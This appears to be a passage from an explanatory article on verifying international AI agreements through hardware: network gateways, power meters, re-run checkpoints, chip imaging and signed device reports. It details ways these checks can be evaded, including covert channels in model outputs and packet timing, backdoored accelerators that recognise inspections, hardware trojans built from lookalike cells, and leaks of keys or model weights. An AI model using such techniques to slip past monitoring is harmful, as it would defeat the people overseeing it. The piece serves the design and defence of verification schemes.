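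1. The host and the inspector produce random numbers together. Each commits to a list of bits before seeing the other's, and the device combines the lists. Two different bits give 1 and two equal bits give 0, so the result is random as long as one party's list is.
2. The gateway overwrites the parts of each data packet's header that could carry a hidden message. It sets padding to zero and uses the shared random numbers for fields that have to be unpredictable.
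3. It holds the packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, which removes most signals in their timing.
4. It calculates a hash of the contents, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single bit, and sends only the hashes to the inspector.
5. The inspector later picks some of the hashes, and the host has to supply the matching data to a secure facility for checking.

Each side supplies the parts that it relies on and monitors the parts supplied by the other. Splitters in the optical fibre give each side a copy of the light passing through, so the host can confirm that the inspector receives correct hashes and nothing else. A splitter is a passive piece of glass and has no processor that could hide a backdoor.

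The inspector only has to check a random sample of the host's records. If 0.1 per cent of the records are false, 3,200 checks have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false record, however much data has passed through the gateway.

Cankaya and colleagues also estimated how much a dishonest host could still hide in the traffic of a data centre with 200,000 processors:

| Hidden route | Capacity | Proposed remedy |
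|---|---|---|
| Choice of words in the AI's answers | About 40 million bits a second | Replay the work exactly |
| Order of packets from different connections | Potentially very high | Impose a fixed order |
| Number of packets in each 10-millisecond window | Up to 19 bits per window | Fix the number for each connection |
| Faked hardware failures | About 1,000 bits a day | Watch the failure rate and add decoy failures |

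The first figure assumes that every processor produces 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) a second and that each token hides 0.1 bit. At 40 million bits a second, the host could smuggle out a one-terabyte AI model in about 2.3 days. The host can hide data this way because computers round numbers slightly differently when they add them in a different order, so an inspector repeating the work has to tolerate small deviations. An inspector with identical hardware can repeat the work exactly if the host records enough detail. The Chinese company DeepSeek has published software that makes a large model's calculations repeatable.

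A buyer state could use a similar gateway to guard against its own chips, since a rigged chip would have to send stolen data through the same cables. But if the chip could hide stolen data in the AI's answers, its maker could still collect it by signing up as an ordinary customer.

So far the design has run only as a software simulation, at about 39 million bits a second. A single cable at the edge of a data centre typically carries 100 billion, about 2,600 times as much. Cankaya and colleagues cite existing equipment that cleans packet headers at that speed, so closing the gap is probably an engineering problem. Guards and physical inspections would still have to rule out secret radio links or signals through the power lines.

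Taps inside the data centre could examine the work more directly, but they would have to handle much more data. At 100 gigabytes a second, one tap would fill a one-terabyte drive every ten seconds, so it could keep only samples. According to Baker and colleagues, nobody yet knows how to tell from such samples whether a cluster ran only the declared program.

### Counting the electricity

Power meters are simpler. The inspector compares the electricity the chips used with the amount the declared work should have needed. Ten thousand H100s at 700 watts each draw 7 megawatts. If the declared work accounts for only 5 megawatts, the other 2 could be running almost 2,900 chips on undeclared work.

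The weakness is imprecision, since an error of 5 per cent in the same hall would hide the work of 500 chips. The host could also declare programs padded with pointless calculations, then skip those calculations and use the time for something else. Metering each chip rather than each rack would give a better estimate but require millions of meters.

Either side could build the meters, and the other could take a sample of them apart. Petrie and Aarne mention an existing prototype that measures power. The host would want slow, coarse readings, because detailed power measurements can reveal what kind of program a chip is running.

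### Running the work again

An inspector can repeat part of a host's work to check whether the host described it truthfully, which electricity figures cannot show. While training a model, a company regularly saves copies of the unfinished model, called checkpoints. The inspector picks two consecutive checkpoints at random, runs the declared program on the declared data starting from the first, and checks whether the result approximately matches the second.

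In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a 2024 report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, Scher and Thiergart propose doing the verification in a data centre that both sides trust. They call such a facility "a tall order" because it would handle the host's most valuable secrets. Baker and colleagues suggest that the inspector supply and secure the computers while the host controls the room around them. The host would search people as they left, block radio signals and limit the information that could leave the room, perhaps to a single yes or no.

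If the inspector repeats the work on the same type of chip that the host used, a backdoor in that chip could falsify the test. A Huawei accelerator might recognise that it was running an inspection and produce the numbers that the host had declared. Baker and colleagues propose three ways to detect this:

- The host could convert its program to run on the inspector's own hardware, although small differences in the results would then be normal.
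- The inspector could predict how fast the chip should run and how much power it should use, then look for discrepancies.
- The inspector could imitate the chip in software on a trusted computer. One expert told them that this costs about 10,000 times as much computing, so an hour's work for one chip would keep an equally fast trusted one busy for almost 14 months.

The last check relies least on the chip, but it is practical only for tiny samples. Converting the program is more realistic and would force a backdoor to imitate normal behaviour closely. The inspector could also surround the suspect accelerators with trusted processors and network equipment, which would give a backdoor fewer opportunities.

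A host could cheat without a backdoor by submitting code that appears to train a model but copies in results prepared earlier. It could also join pieces of different training runs and present them as one. Ordering the training data by a verifiable random procedure would defeat many such tricks, but nobody has shown that the known checks would catch all of them.

### Staff, spies and undeclared chips

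The verification layers that depend on people need little new technology. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google named 1,254 to its first Gemini models, so a secret project of that size would risk a leak. Baker and colleagues expect the risk of leaks to become a weaker safeguard as AI does more of the research. A government could also limit a violation to a small, closely watched team.

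People, including spies, matter most for finding chips that nobody has declared. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for international AI agreements in *How to Catch a GPU*. Four included both checks built into chips and external devices, and three included re-running declared work. All these methods apply only to chips that the inspector already knows about.

The research group Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that owned them. It had located the data centres housing only 15 per cent of the total, although it had looked only for large sites. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites can reliably spot data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. They conclude that as dangerous AI comes to need less computing power, finding hidden chips will be the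 first part of an agreement to fail. They are more optimistic about chips inside the system, since inspectors could always insist on cutting the power if other checks left too much doubt.

### Does the chip match the published design?

Each of these schemes needs at least one device that somebody has to trust, and publishing the device's design removes only some of the doubt. According to Baker and colleagues, the inspector has to check that the design contains no backdoor, that the layout sent to the factory matches the design, and that the finished chip matches the layout. Someone also has to examine the memory that holds the first firmware to run, since malicious firmware could falsify the chip's measurement of it.

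To compare a chip with its layout, technicians remove its layers one at a time and photograph each under an electron microscope, which destroys the chip. Modern chips have up to 100 layers, and Baker and colleagues suggest saving time by grinding many copies down to different depths at once. One complete set of images could then use up 100 chips. X-ray imaging can leave a chip intact, but it either lacks the resolution or requires a particle accelerator.

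Even good images of a chip may not be enough to verify it. Designers assemble digital chips from standard cells, small ready-made circuits that each perform a simple logical operation. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) studied images of four chips with features from 90 down to 28 nanometres, and in every chip they found cells that looked the same but gave opposite outputs. For instance, one cell outputs 1 when its two inputs differ, and its lookalike outputs 1 when they are equal.

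They used such pairs to design a backdoor for Ibex, an open-source processor core. The backdoor gives an ordinary program privileges it should not have. An examiner could not have told the altered core from the original in images like those they studied. OpenTitan, an open-source security chip that Aarne and Petrie name as a promising starting point for FlexHEG, uses Ibex.

The study assumes that the original design was trustworthy and that someone swapped cells on the way to the factory or inside it. Its results also depend on image quality. Microscopy that reveals the chemical treatment of the silicon might distinguish some of the cells that look alike, but would cost much more. A cheaper defence is to identify these pairs in advance and leave them out of sensitive chips. Dorschel and colleagues think this would have little effect on the chips' size or speed.

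Older manufacturing processes make chips easier to inspect because the features are larger. The 28-nanometre chip had markedly more lookalike cells than the others, though the 90-nanometre chip had some too. A meter or a simple signing device could use an old process without much loss, but an AI accelerator could not, because its speed depends on billions of tiny transistors. A guarantee processor that had to keep up with an accelerator might also need a newer process.

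*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) reviews the available methods and concludes that no single one gives enough protection. It recommends combining several, concentrating on the most critical chips, and involving neutral organisations in the checking.

### How many devices to open

Because the best inspection destroys the device, inspectors have to rely on samples. If a fraction *p* of a large batch has been altered and they open *n* devices at random, the chance of finding at least one altered device is

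1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

With 1 per cent altered and 300 opened, that is 1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 95 per cent. Rarer alterations require far larger samples:

| Share of devices altered | Devices to open for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

The table assumes that inspectors recognise every altered device they open. If they recognise only one in ten, and 1 per cent of devices are altered, they have a 26 per cent chance of finding one in a sample of 300, the same as if 0.1 per cent were altered and they recognised every one.

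As with treaty sensors, inspectors will miss a fault they cannot recognise, even if every device has it and they open 300 of them. A flaw in the design, like those in Crypto AG's algorithms, calls for better analysis or for a second device built by someone else.

Aarne and Petrie suggest testing one finished device in 1,000. A saboteur who slipped in 1,000 altered devices would then have a 63 per cent chance of being caught, but one who needed only a single altered device would almost always succeed. They note that a single device may be enough to steal a powerful model. They therefore also propose stationing representatives of each bloc in the factory and distributing the finished devices at random, so that a saboteur could not steer an altered one to a chosen customer.

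### One hidden bit an hour

A device that passes every inspection might still leak a little information through its reports, using the kind of subliminal channel that Simmons found in treaty sensors. If it signs one report an hour and can hide one bit in each, it can leak 24 × 365 = 8,760 bits a year, enough for 34 encryption keys of 256 bits.

The same channel would take about 900 million years to send a one-terabyte AI model. Keys are the greater danger, because anyone who has one can decrypt the messages it protects, as the agencies did with Crypto AG's CSE-280.

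A fixed report format removes most of the places where a device could hide data. The two sides would agree on the length and order of the fields, ban optional ones, and use a signature scheme that allows only one valid signature for each report. They would also round the measurements. A power reading of 6,412,873 watts has five more digits than one rounded to 6.4 megawatts, and a rigged device could use those digits to send 16 bits of hidden data.

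The host can then pass every report through a relay, a computer the host controls that sits between the device and the outside world. The relay would check each report against the agreed format and the readings from the host's own meters, then forward it at a set time so that small delays could not carry a message. The relay could not forge a report because it would not have the signing key. FlexHEG devices can encrypt data so that only a regulator can read it, so the host would have to insist on readable reports.

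Reporting less often also helps. A device that hid one bit in each monthly report would need more than 21 years to send a 256-bit key.

Some leakage would remain. A device designed to miss one hourly report a year could convey about 13 bits through which of the year's 8,760 hours it missed. The host would at least notice the missing report, and could replace a device that failed too often.

The relay should also block incoming messages. Baker and colleagues point out that sabotage would probably require an inspector to send a command to many monitoring devices at once, which is harder if the devices are kept off the internet. Blocking incoming messages conflicts with FlexHEG's regular firmware updates. A host could deliver the updates by hand after its own experts had examined them, but it would still need someone else's approval to keep its chips running.

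### From designs to working equipment

Much of this hardware is still at an early stage. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Hardware AI Governance Lab*, which brings together several of the researchers behind these proposals, expected to release its first hardware design profile in late 2026 and support working demonstrations later. Petrie and Aarne had set 2027 as the target for deploying FlexHEG at scale, because companies were about to build enormous data centres that might remain in use for years. Cankaya and colleagues think a few engineers could build a demonstration gateway in a few months.

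Rival governments would need more than a demonstration. Baker and colleagues recommend trying prototypes in voluntary pilot programmes, then inviting experts, perhaps including intelligence agencies, to try to break them before mass production. An agency that found a flaw might keep it secret to use later, so each side would probably want its own experts to test the hardware.

If states needed an agreement sooner, on-site inspections could replace some of the missing technology. Scher and Thiergart note that inspectors could start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras immediately. The host would have to let foreign officials into some of its most sensitive buildings, but it could watch what they did there.
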